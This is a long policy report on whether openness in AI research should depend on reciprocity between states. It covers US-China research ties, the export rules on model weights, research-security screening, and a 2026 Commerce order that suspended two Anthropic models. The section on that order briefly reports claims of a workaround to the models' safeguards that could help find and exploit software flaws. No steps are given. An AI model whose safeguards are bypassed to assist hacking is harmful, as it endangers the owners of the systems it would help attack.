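# Should openness in frontier AI research depend on reciprocity between states?

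## What would it mean to make AI research openness reciprocal?

Reciprocity in research openness is the principle that a state's access to other countries' science should depend on the access it gives to its own. In AI, the principle would govern whether laboratories publish their methods, whether developers release trained models for anyone to download, and which foreign researchers may work in a laboratory or use its systems. Most of the debate concerns the United States and China, which are the two largest producers of AI research and each other's main partners. In an interview for Welch and Schneider's *AI’s Regulatory Future* (2023), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, estimated that the two countries collaborated almost five times as often as the next pair.

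DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose language model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, illustrates the complaint that openness is not reciprocal. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote in a post reported by IBTimes UK in *'The Power of Open Source'* that DeepSeek had profited from open research and open source, including two Meta products: PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, and Llama, a family of downloadable models. By May 2026, leading AI staff at private firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, needed official approval to travel overseas, Bloomberg Law reported in *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). By September the rule also covered the spouses and children of some executives, according to 黃's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), though the curbs were not a blanket ban.

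The other half of the complaint is about databases. China's largest academic portal, China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), holds an estimated 90% or more of the country's scholarly publications, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023). From 1 April 2023, CNKI cut foreign universities off from dissertations, conference proceedings, statistical yearbooks and the national census. *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (Society for Chinese Studies Librarians, 2023) also lists patents. CNKI blamed Chinese rules on sending data across borders in its *Notice of Suspension of Partial Services*.

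China and the US are each open in some ways and closed in others. CNKI's main journals database, which carries almost every Chinese journal, stayed available to foreigners, according to the South China Morning Post's *A portal to China is closing, at least temporarily*. LeCun also pointed out in his post that DeepSeek had published its own work, so everyone could profit from it. The US faces a similar complaint, judging by a headline in the state newspaper China Daily, *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026). *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), in The Straits Times, reports that the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers, while China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers them large grants. A "closed state", then, is one that restricts the outflow of its research, data or researchers more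 than the states whose work it uses do. States can be closed to different degrees, and a state can be closed in one respect but not in another.

### Six channels

Research crosses borders through six channels. Reciprocity depends on their excludability, which is whether a supplier can deny something to one recipient while others still receive it.

| Channel | What crosses the border | Can a government shut out one state? |
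|---|---|---|
| Papers | Written methods and results | No, once they are online |
| Code | Software that others can run and alter | No, once it is public |
| Weights | A model's trained parameters, which anyone with suitable hardware can run | No, once the developer has released them |
| Hosted access | Use of a model that stays on its developer's computers | Largely, though users can disguise who and where they are |
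| Data | Datasets and databases | Yes, where the holder controls the log-ins |
| People | Students, staff and visitors | Yes, through visas, hiring rules and exit permits |

When a laboratory publishes a paper, a code repository or a set of model weights, it makes the work available to every country. A licence can forbid use in a named country, but thousands of people will hold the files and any of them can pass them on. To keep the work from one state, the laboratory has to withhold it from everyone, including universities at home.

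Hosted access allows finer choices. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a strict version, in which outside researchers would reach sensitive AI systems only through monitored cloud connections, after identity checks and with a detailed audit of what they did. Even then, customers can use a model's answers to train their own model, a practice known as distillation. Leakage is the share of withheld research that reaches the excluded state anyway, whether by copying, through third countries, with people or by rediscovery. Restricting people raises a different problem, because a government can stop a particular person at the border quite effectively, but that person may have had no say in the policy the government is responding to.

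A single project can also be open through some channels and closed through others. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) notes that a team can deposit its data, release its code and publish in an open-access journal, and so satisfy all its funder's openness rules, even though nobody outside can download, inspect or rerun the model at the centre of the work. In a reciprocal bargain, two states could therefore each promise "open publication" and exchange very different things.

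Published science resembles what economists call a public good, because one person's use of a paper leaves no less for others and the publisher cannot exclude particular readers. But a paper is of little use to someone who cannot act on it. Sheehan told Welch and Schneider that machine learning is highly replicable, and that researchers anywhere can rebuild a result soon after it appears online if they have coding skill, computing power and data.

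Some research skill is never written down. Sheehan traced many founders and technology chiefs of Chinese internet and AI companies to Microsoft Research Asia, a laboratory that Microsoft opened in Beijing in the late 1990s. They learned by working there, and reading Microsoft's papers would hardly have replaced that experience. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), a Singapore-based scholar named Li said of tighter borders, "What stops moving is the tacit layer," meaning the unwritten know-how that people carry with them. So a government that ends joint projects still leaves the published results within its rival's reach, as Sheehan warned American policymakers. To limit what the rival can do with those results, it has to act on equipment or people.

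### Two kinds of reciprocity

Reciprocity is one way for states to cooperate without a common government to enforce their bargains. Robert Keohane's *Reciprocity in international relations* (International Organization, 1986) distinguishes two kinds. Specific reciprocity is an exchange of items of equivalent value between specified partners, as when two countries cut tariffs on each other's goods. Applied to research, it means giving access only in exchange for comparable access, item by item, and withdrawing it if the other side does not reciprocate. Diffuse reciprocity operates within a group whose members keep no strict account of what each gives and receives. A laboratory that publishes a method on these terms expects the field as a whole to keep publishing, without expecting something back from each reader.

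Keohane based the contrast between specific and diffuse reciprocity on the sociologist Peter Blau's distinction between economic exchange, which specifies benefits precisely and needs no trust, and social exchange, which rests on a general sense of obligation. Diffuse reciprocity lasts as long as the group functions, so it can survive a member who takes without giving, but perhaps not many of them. Specific reciprocity allows no such members, but it is difficult to apply. Someone has to judge whether contributions are equivalent, and it is hard to say how many dissertations one set of model weights is worth. The giver must also be able to exclude those who don't reciprocate, but threatening to withhold papers, code and weights from one reader means threatening to withhold them from every reader. Keohane thought neither kind of reciprocity was a perfect formula for cooperation.

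The usual argument for specific reciprocity comes from game theory. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side most prefers to hold back while the other cooperates, then mutual cooperation, then mutual refusal, and least prefers to cooperate alone. If the game repeats without a known end, a player who answers refusal with refusal can make cooperation the other's better choice. Applying this argument to research depends on whether research has the same structure. Hadrien Pouget, Sheehan's colleague at Carnegie, explained in the same 2023 interview that AI companies had published largely for their own benefit, because a reputation for leading the field attracts talent. A laboratory in that position would rather publish regardless of what its rival does, and it hurts itself when it stops. Keohane's notes cite a similar point about trade from Arthur Dunkel, then head of the world trade body GATT, who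 saw no economic sense in a country answering foreign barriers with costly barriers of its own. But Dunkel allowed that a country may benefit from delaying the opening of its market if the delay induces others to open theirs sooner. As AI methods gain commercial value, companies give up more by sharing them, so AI research may be moving closer to a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Official texts often use "reciprocity" in a third sense, for something that good researchers do, which is closest to Keohane's diffuse kind. In its 2021 Research Compact the G7, a group of seven large advanced democracies, declared that "Openness, reciprocity and cooperation are shared G7 values". A year later, in *Common Values and Principles on Research Security and Research Integrity*, the G7 (2022) governments listed reciprocity as an example of research integrity, alongside honesty and academic freedom, and called for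 "reciprocal sharing" of methods, data and results from unclassified research. They did not include it in their eight principles of research security, the rules by which governments, funders and universities guard research against theft, undisclosed ties and unwanted transfer. They tied the strength of a safeguard to the potential for misuse and the overall level of risk, and nowhere told universities to refuse partners whose countries share too little.

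*Moving Past a Binary Framework* (Biggs, 2026) traces the history of the compact's companion phrase, "as open as possible and as secure as necessary". The European Union introduced the original, "as open as possible, as closed as necessary", around 2016 to guide grant-holders on which research datasets to release. Canada extended it to research partnerships in general in 2019, changing "closed" to "secure", and the G7 followed in 2021. The EU's member governments returned to "closed" in a 2024 recommendation, but left it unclear whether they meant research outputs or cooperation itself. In 2025 the International Science Council objected to any extension "beyond legitimate need".

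Biggs, a former American diplomat, thinks the phrase suits data, because a holder either shares a file or does not, but is misleading about collaboration, where well-understood limits can make partners more willing to share. The argument is persuasive for joint projects and for people. It is less persuasive for model weights, which are files that a developer either releases or keeps. In any case, "necessary" in this phrase refers to dangers, privacy and property, not to what a partner gives back.

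### What "exploit" can mean

People who say that a state exploits open research may have any of three things in mind, and the remedies differ.

The mildest charge is that the state's laboratories used what others had freely published. Some observers accused DeepSeek of "free riding" on Llama and on Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. The Linux Foundation replied, in *DeepSeek Proves It*, that open source exists so that others will build on earlier work. That seems a fair answer to this charge, since someone who uses published work as its publisher intended has broken no rule. That the observers also named Qwen, a Chinese model, suggests that the charge has little to do with nationality.

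A different complaint is that some people take more from open research than they contribute. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, made it in a *TIME* interview that Welch and Schneider discussed in March 2023. He spoke of "freeloaders", people "who are reading but not contributing to that information base", and included nation states without naming any. Judging this complaint requires an account of what each party contributes and takes. An American company that studies DeepSeek's papers and keeps its own methods secret fits the description as well as a Chinese ministry does. The remedy Hassabis hinted at, ending the industry's habit of open publication, would close the literature to contributors as well as freeloaders.

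Taking by deception covers theft, false identities and hidden affiliations. In July 2026 the White House accused China of stealing from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. If such a charge is true, the theft is wrong however much research the accused state shares. Reading published research, however, is not theft, even if the reader's state publishes nothing. The G7 governments blurred the distinction between theft and a failure to reciprocate in 2022, when they described bad-faith actors as people who take knowledge without authorisation and "without recognizing or reciprocating the effort" of those who paid for it or did it.

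### Four answers

Advocates of unconditional openness would keep publishing regardless of what other states do. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist who testified about DeepSeek to the science committee of the US House of Representatives, argued that open academic research is critically important. Companies have made a narrower case for open weights. Miller (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* that Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta joined more than 20 technology firms in urging American policymakers to avoid broad restrictions on open-weight models, a position that leaves room for narrow restrictions.

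Risk-based limits would close particular research because of the harm it could do. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, for example, proposes monitored connections for work in which openness may help attackers more than defenders, as with some biological research. It also concedes the main objection, that restriction concentrates power and that wide access may speed up the discovery of countermeasures.

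Under specific reciprocity, a state would base another state's access to its research on that state's conduct, deciding each channel of access separately. The science and technology agreement between the United States and China is one of several that include terms of this kind.

The remaining answer is openness among allies only. *Capitalizing on the G7 Research Compact* (Broadman, Guile and colleagues, 2021) proposed building the rules for scientific collaboration into trade and investment agreements. Their earlier working paper, *From the Birth of the G7’s “Compact on Research Collaboration”* (2021), had suggested that the compact could prove pivotal. Such rules would bind and benefit the countries that signed. A club of allies would probably practise diffuse reciprocity among its members and exclude other countries. Membership would not necessarily depend on how much a country shared,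 so an ally that restricted access to its databases could stay in while a more open country was left out.

Risk-based and reciprocal limits are easy to confuse because both end with a refused visa or a blocked account. Risk-based limits apply to partners judged to be dangerous, while reciprocal limits apply to partners judged not to share back. If a state published all its AI research but put foreign discoveries straight into weapons, a risk-based rule would keep its laboratories out and a reciprocal rule would let them in. A small, peaceful country that refused to share its medical records would be let in under a risk-based rule and kept out under a reciprocal one.

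Greater openness by the other state would also satisfy the condition for lifting a reciprocal limit, but it may do nothing to satisfy the condition for lifting a risk-based one. CNKI, the Chinese academic database, said it cut off foreign universities to comply with data law, and Bloomberg's sources said China's travel curbs were meant to keep technology and expertise from reaching the United States. Neither reason depends on how open America is, so neither would lapse if America opened further.

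## How do export rules decide what foreign researchers may see?

In the United States, the answer lies mostly in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces. The EAR govern "dual-use" items: goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. Other agencies handle most weapons and nuclear technology. When a laboratory wants to share a piece of AI research with a foreigner, its lawyers work through five questions in order:

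1. Is it "technology" or "software" within the reach of the EAR?
2. Has the laboratory published it, or does it come from fundamental research that the laboratory means to publish?
3. If neither, where does it fall on the government's list of controlled items?
4. What is the recipient's nationality?
5. Does that item need a licence for that country, and does an exception apply?

If the answer to question 2 is yes, the lawyers can stop. They never get as far as the recipient's passport.

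### What the rules leave out

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* applies the EAR to everything inside the United States, to items of American origin anywhere in the world, and to some foreign products that contain or derive from American technology. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, make or use an item. Much AI research fits that description, so the two exclusions in question 2 matter more to scientists than any other part of the rules.

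The exclusion for published material covers unclassified technology and software that the public can obtain and pass on without restriction. eCFR's *Published*, the text of the exclusion in the government's online code, lists subscriptions open to any buyer, public libraries, open conferences and public websites among the ways to publish. A researcher may also send an unpublished manuscript to foreign co-authors, editors and referees if the researcher intends to make it public should a journal or conference accept it. Some encryption software stays under control even after publication, as do files that a computer-controlled machine can use directly to make a gun or its frame.

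The fundamental research exclusion covers work that has not yet been published. The regulations define fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists normally publish and share widely, provided that the researchers have not agreed to limits meant to protect trade secrets or national security. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it. Both companies and universities can use the exclusion. Research still qualifies if a sponsor checks a draft for its own trade secrets or briefly delays publication to protect a patent.

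Berkeley Lab, a federal research laboratory in California, tells its staff that a project does lose the exclusion if they let a sponsor approve publication or accept limits on which nationalities may join the team. The nationality condition complicates attempts to make access reciprocal. If a sponsor barred one country's citizens because their government shares too little, and the laboratory agreed, the whole project could come under the export rules. The laboratory would then have to consider the nationality of every other foreigner on the team.

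The exclusion stops applying to a result once a laboratory decides to keep it proprietary, and the result then comes under the EAR. The exclusion also covers only what a project produces, so controlled technology that a laboratory brings in for the research stays controlled.

### Directive 189

The definition of fundamental research dates from September 1985, when the Reagan administration adopted National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. Officials worried that the Soviet Union and its allies were acquiring American technology for military use, and that their intelligence services were targeting universities and federal laboratories. But a National Academy of Sciences panel had concluded in 1982 that open science contributed little to these losses.

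The administration decided that the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control, an agency could restrict the work only by classifying it. An agency that thought a project dangerous had to decide whether to classify it before awarding the grant, and had to review its grants periodically afterwards. The White House announcement (Reagan Library, 1985) presented the policy as a response to widespread concern that curbs on technology could restrain the free exchange of science.

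This decision concerned how to treat a rival that took American research and published far less of its own on militarily useful subjects. Reagan's officials defended openness because they thought American science depended on a free exchange of ideas. That was a reason to keep publishing whatever Moscow did, and they did not make openness conditional on Soviet openness.

Directive 189 offers weaker protection than its supporters sometimes suggest. It applies only to federally funded research, and it permits restrictions "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", an exception Congress has since used to limit some federally funded work with China. Soon after universities welcomed the directive, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, found a loophole in it and its cover memorandum. Day to day, researchers rely on an exclusion in a Commerce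 Department regulation, which is broader than the directive because it applies regardless of who funds the work, but which the department could amend.

### Lists, passports and licences

If neither exclusion applies, the laboratory looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code and a set of countries for which exporters need a licence. Anything within the EAR but not on the list is labelled EAR99 and usually needs no licence, unless the government has barred the recipient or use.

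US law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Letting a visitor read a screen or talking with them can count as a release. The relevant country is the one where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident, so an engineer born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign.

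Deemed export rules are an awkward way to respond to another state's conduct because they go by a researcher's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, which may have little to do with where the researcher trained or which government can pressure them.

### How model weights entered the rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Biden administration published in its last week in office, added model weights to the control list. Entry 4E091 covers the weights of closed models that took at least 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) operations to train. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the agency used computation as a rough measure of a model's performance. The agency chose to control weights because other developers can often find a model's architecture and supporting code in public, or work them out, far more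 easily than they can train new weights. A thief can also copy weights anywhere in the world at once.

The agency required a licence to send such weights to any country. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, another law firm's analysis, it would presume approval for companies based in a short list of partner countries and presume denial for everyone else. The 18 partners included Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia and Taiwan. However, eCFR's *Regional stability*, the section that contains the licence requirement, exempts deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies based in a listed country or the United States, whatever the employees' nationality. A Chinese engineer on the permanent staff of an American developer could therefore keep working with its weights.

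The agency required no licence for open weights. Perkins Coie noted that the agency also exempted closed models no better than the best open one, so each stronger open release would exempt some closed models too. The agency placed no new restrictions on foreigners who use a model through an app or a programming interface, but it claimed authority over weights trained abroad on American-controlled chips.

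The diffusion rule never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, it still had not rescinded the rule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the Commerce Department had taken none of the formal steps that rescission requires. It also found that the announcement was a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. Pillsbury, a law firm, advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the diffusion rule, because it remains law and the government has five years to bring a case.

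### Four cases

If a team at an American university that includes two Chinese citizens develops a new way to train language models and posts the paper online, the Chinese members need no licence at any stage. The fundamental research exclusion covers the drafts and discussions, and the paper counts as published once it is online. A sensitive subject would not change this unless the work were classified. The official questions and answers in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) included the case of a scientist whose paper fell in a field that needed a licence for every country except Canada. The scientist could still send it to a foreign journal without a licence, because the planned publication would make the results public.

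The same exclusion applies when a company puts a model's weights on a public website. The company need not ask who will download them, even if it expects military laboratories in rival states to do so. However, the exclusion requires that the public be free to pass the material on, and some developers attach conditions to their downloads. If a developer forbids users to redistribute the files, the law might not treat them as published.

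Suppose a doctoral student from China wants to examine the weights of a model trained by a university laboratory. If the laboratory intends to release the weights with its paper, they are a product of fundamental research and the student may see them. If the professor decides to publish the paper but keep the weights private, the weights come under the EAR, and showing them to the student becomes a deemed export to China. Even then, the laboratory needs a licence only if the weights are on the control list, and a university's own training run will rarely come near the threshold of 10^26 operations.

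The answer may be different if a company lends the laboratory the weights of a leading closed model for a safety study. The student's findings would be fundamental research, but the exclusion does not cover inputs such as the borrowed weights, so entry 4E091 would apply. A doctoral student may well not qualify as a permanent regular employee, and the government would presume against a licence for China. However, Commerce has said it will not enforce the entry.

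**A company's internal training code.** A foreign engineer joins an American AI company and reads its private training code. The company has not published the code and does not intend to, so neither exclusion applies, and giving the engineer access is a deemed export. But the entry for AI models covers weights, not training code. Unless the code has a special connection to a listed item, it is probably EAR99 and the company needs no licence. If the engineer took the code to their home country on a laptop, that would be an actual export and would need its own licence check.

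The rules are often less strict for foreign staff than for foreign customers. American controls on advanced AI chips require licences to ship the hardware and related technology abroad, but they exempt deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals within the United States. The exemption is narrower for some other technology. For gate-all-around transistors, an advanced chip design, it excludes people from China and other high-risk countries.

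The EAR regulate selective sharing but not publication, which is awkward for specific reciprocity. An American company may publish its model weights without a licence, yet may need one to show unpublished weights to a single foreign student. Reciprocal access is selective by definition, so a state that wanted to trade access item by item would be relying on sharing that is already subject to licensing. A developer who disliked the terms could avoid them by publishing.

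### The order of June 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department took a very different approach to two Anthropic models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order on 12 June to end all access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

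The government was concerned about hacking. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, cites public reports that an American company had warned senior officials of a way around the models' safeguards, which might give users abilities such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them without such a workaround.

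Every customer lost access, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Closing hosted access selectively, which is supposed to be relatively easy, depends on what the supplier knows about its users. An email address and a payment card do not necessarily show a user's citizenship, and an American address would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners living in America.

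Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the order, relied on two legal provisions. Mayer Brown identifies one as a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is an EAR provision that lets the agency tell a particular company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department often sends similar "is-informed" letters to makers of chips and chip equipment, usually about particular customers. It had never sent one that covered every foreign national in the world.

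Lawyers questioned the order on several grounds. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog called it odd to cite a provision about military intelligence in a defined set of countries and then shut out foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown noted that the department had not previously treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as controlled technology. Lutnick's letter also did not identify any controlled item that someone would need the models to develop, make or use. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access.

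The remote-access objection looks the hardest for the government to answer, since the government's own published opinions support it. Rozenshtein (2026), however, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority for the order plausible and the facts unclear. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Lutnick eased the controls before withdrawing them. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes a letter of 26 June that let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown, the exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic, but it did not cover Fable 5. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing the bureau's evaluation of the risks they "now presented", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5,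 Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored access the next day.

The order was withdrawn in exchange for promises from Anthropic. DW, citing a letter that Reuters had seen, reported that the company had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Anthropic also added filters that block more cybersecurity tasks, though they also send some routine coding requests to an older model. No foreign government could have had the order lifted by opening its own laboratories. The order did not distinguish allies from rivals, since a researcher in London lost access on the same terms as one in Beijing.

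The text of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) in force on 17 August 2026 still excluded both published material and fundamental research, and the wording on fundamental research had not changed since June 2016. As Mayer Brown describes it, the Remote Access Security Act would not change this, because it concerns remote access to items already subject to the EAR, and published research is not. The firearms exception is a precedent for controlling certain open weights. It keeps a file under control even after someone has posted it online, because a machine can turn the file directly into a weapon.

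### Risk, not reciprocity

These rules are not reciprocal. None of the five questions is about whether the recipient's country publishes its research, shares its data or admits foreign scientists. The agency sorts countries by the danger that technology sent there will reach a hostile army or intelligence service. For the diffusion rule's list of partner countries, it chose places whose governments had acted to stop advanced technology from being diverted, and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served the security interests of the United States and its allies.

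American export law contains something like reciprocity, based on shared restrictions. In a rule on chips, quantum technology and 3D printing, the Bureau of Industry and Security created a licence exception for countries that had adopted equivalent controls. The chip equipment rules contain a similar exemption for certain goods shipped from abroad, if the country they come from lists the same items and reviews licence applications in the same way. A government gets easier access to American technology by refusing similar technology to the same third countries that America refuses. This arrangement gives nobody a reason to share more science.

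Australia's Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act of 2024 made it an offence to supply listed military and dual-use technology to many foreigners inside Australia without a permit, much like the American rule on deemed exports. The act exempts fundamental research and supplies to citizens of America, Britain and about two dozen other friendly countries. Australia tightened its controls on other foreigners partly to meet an American condition, and gained freer trade in defence technology with America in return. Congress had offered this to Australia and Britain if their export controls were comparable to America's.

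## How do universities and funders screen foreign partners, and do any rules require reciprocity?

Universities and funders in the United States, Europe and Canada screen foreign partners almost entirely for risk. A few rules mention reciprocity. Of these, the US-China science agreement comes closest to requiring it between the two countries, but it does not cover AI.

This screening is part of research security. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, distinguishes research security from classification and export rules, which control information. Research security deals with researchers' relationships and behaviour, including who else employs them, who pays them and what they have promised in return. It therefore covers work that the fundamental research exclusion frees from export control. For example, a professor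 who may lawfully publish a method can still lose a grant for hiding a post at a foreign university.

### What an American applicant declares

The central US document is National Security Presidential Memorandum 33, which President Trump signed on 14 January 2021. The Biden administration kept it and wrote the detailed instructions, which require applicants for federal research money to list their academic and professional posts, paid or unpaid, at home or abroad. Applicants must also list their other research funding, including help in kind such as laboratory space or staff. Universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding must run a security programme that includes training and rules for foreign travel.

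The approach grew out of older rules on research integrity. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, discovered a series of policy violations involving foreign actors and set up a working group on foreign influence. The emphasis on honesty has lasted. Applicants break the disclosure rules if they conceal a post in China but not if they declare it, although a reviewer may still object to the post.

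Congress went further with talent programmes, through which governments recruit scientists from abroad. The best known is China's Thousand Talents Plan, launched in 2008. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars researchers from federal awards while they belong to a "malign" foreign talent programme. A programme is malign if its sponsor is of concern, which chiefly means based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and its terms are improper. Improper terms include requiring the researcher to pass on intellectual property without permission, recruit colleagues, hide the arrangement from the American funder or give up the right to leave the programme.

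The same law contains one of the few mentions of reciprocity in American research security. It tells agencies not to prohibit international projects that involve "open and reciprocal exchange of scientific information", unless an institution or talent programme on the Pentagon's lists funds, organises or manages them. But Congress did not define "reciprocal" or tell anyone to measure reciprocity. The word describes normal, harmless science here, much as it does in the G7's text on research integrity.

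Under Section 117 of the Higher Education Act, universities must also tell the Education Department twice a year about foreign gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more from one source in a year. The same terms apply to British and Chinese gifts. In July 2026 the State Department was cracking down on universities that take money from foreign entities on government watch lists, according to CBS News' *Universities receive millions in funding from foreign entities*. These rules address the influence a donor might buy and do not depend on what the donor's country shares.

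### The Pentagon's list

Section 1286 of the defence act for fiscal 2019, as Congress later amended it, requires the Pentagon to list foreign institutions that it links to improper technology transfer, espionage or similar conduct. The first public list appeared in June 2023. By July 2026 it had 130 entries, 88 of them Chinese, China Daily reported. That month the Pentagon added Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, two of China's leading research universities. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy under China's commerce ministry, said the list now reached beyond the universities traditionally associated with China's defence sector. The ministry promised "necessary measures" in response but did not specify them.

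Alongside the first list, the Pentagon published a decision matrix for staff who review proposals for fundamental research. Staff use it to assess each of the project's main researchers on talent programmes, sources of funding, patents, and ties to organisations on government lists. Depending on how serious and how recent a tie is, the outcome ranges from no action, through funding with conditions, to rejection. The conditions might require a researcher to resign a foreign post, take extra training or report more often, or the university to replace that person on the team.

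More recently, the Pentagon told 30 universities that they could lose federal money unless they examined their foreign partnerships (Peck 2026, *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*). The universities ended more than 80 collaborations as a result, according to *Moolenaar* (2026), a press release from the House Select Committee on the CCP. The committee, which was set up to examine competition with the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the audits. The number is weak evidence of how many projects were dangerous, because a university that could lose its federal funding has good reason to end a doubtful partnership instead of defending it.

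### A grant with a co-author in China

Suppose a computer scientist at an American university applies for a grant in autumn 2026 from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic computer science. The project aims to make language models cheaper to train. The applicant has written two papers with a colleague at a Chinese university and wants to write a third.

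Screening starts with forms on which applicants list their posts and funding and certify that they do not belong to a malign talent programme. Having a Chinese co-author does not count as a post or a source of funding. But if the Chinese university has lent the applicant computing time for the work, that is support in kind, and omitting it could cause more trouble than the collaboration itself. The NSF also collects the names of recent co-authors, mainly to avoid picking them as referees.

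The next check is on the co-author's employer. Until the summer, the NSF weighed the security risk of a collaboration against its benefits, case by case. In July it announced that its money could no longer pay for collaborations with entities on the government's restricted-party lists, or with their employees, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*. If the co-author's Chinese university is on one of those lists, the applicant has to drop the co-author from the project or find other funding, whatever the co-author's own record.

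If the university is on no such list, the joint work can go ahead, subject to the NSF's own risk review. Under its TRUST framework, introduced in 2024 and tried first on quantum research, the agency looks for problematic appointments, undeclared ties and foreseeable national security uses of the research. Work on cheaper training for language models might well raise a question about national security uses. Whether or not the university is listed, the two earlier papers should not disqualify the application, since the ban applies only to the agency's future spending.

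A reviewer at a Pentagon research office would instead use the matrix to examine the applicant's own funding, patents and affiliations, and might offer conditions, which the NSF's ban does not allow.

If the applicant drops the colleague and wins the grant, federal policy requires the resulting paper and its supporting data to be free to the public without an embargo, according to the Congressional Research Service. The former co-author still gets the results, so the ban withholds only the know-how the two would have gained from each other.

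In this review, officials do not consider whether the Chinese university shares its data, releases its models or accepts American visitors, and a colleague's record of publishing data and code does not affect the outcome.

### Proposals in Congress

Some members of Congress want the screening to cover past collaborations. The House version of the fiscal 2026 defence bill included the SAFE Research Act, sponsored by John Moolenaar, the select committee's Republican chairman. It would have denied federal science funding to researchers who had collaborated with "hostile foreign entities" in the previous five years. Universities and scientific societies objected that its definitions were broad enough to cover ordinary co-authorship and student supervision. In the example above, the two old papers could have disqualified the applicant. House and Senate negotiators dropped the measure from the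 final act, which Trump signed in December 2025.

Its supporters have since obtained part of what they wanted without a law. Moolenaar called the NSF's ban "commendable and commonsense" and said every federal agency should follow the Pentagon and the NSF. *Bill to Defund Universities With CCP Ties Gains Momentum in Congress* (Rodriguez, 2026), an article in the conservative Daily Signal, reported that a bill to cut taxpayer funding to universities with Chinese Communist Party ties was gaining support in June 2026.

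The defence bill for fiscal 2027 is the obvious next opportunity for legislation, because the annual defence act gave the Pentagon its Section 1286 list and nearly included the SAFE Research Act. By mid-October 2026 the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only cleared the Armed Services Committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. Congress was still considering what to include in early December, judging by The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

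### Europe and Canada

The European Union has been more reluctant to name countries. In May 2024 its member governments adopted a non-binding recommendation on research security. It advises universities and funders to consider the combination of their own vulnerabilities, the field of research, the partner organisation and the country where it is based. The approach is "country-agnostic", meaning that the same assessment applies to every foreign partner, although the result may differ greatly between a Swiss partner and a Russian one.

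The European Union is stricter about research it funds. Its research funding programme, Horizon Europe, is worth more than €90 billion over seven years. The programme's law lets the European Commission limit particular calls for proposals to organisations from the Union and selected other countries, to protect strategic interests or security. From 2023 the Commission also barred organisations based in China from "innovation actions", the projects closest to the market, but left many earlier-stage projects open to them.

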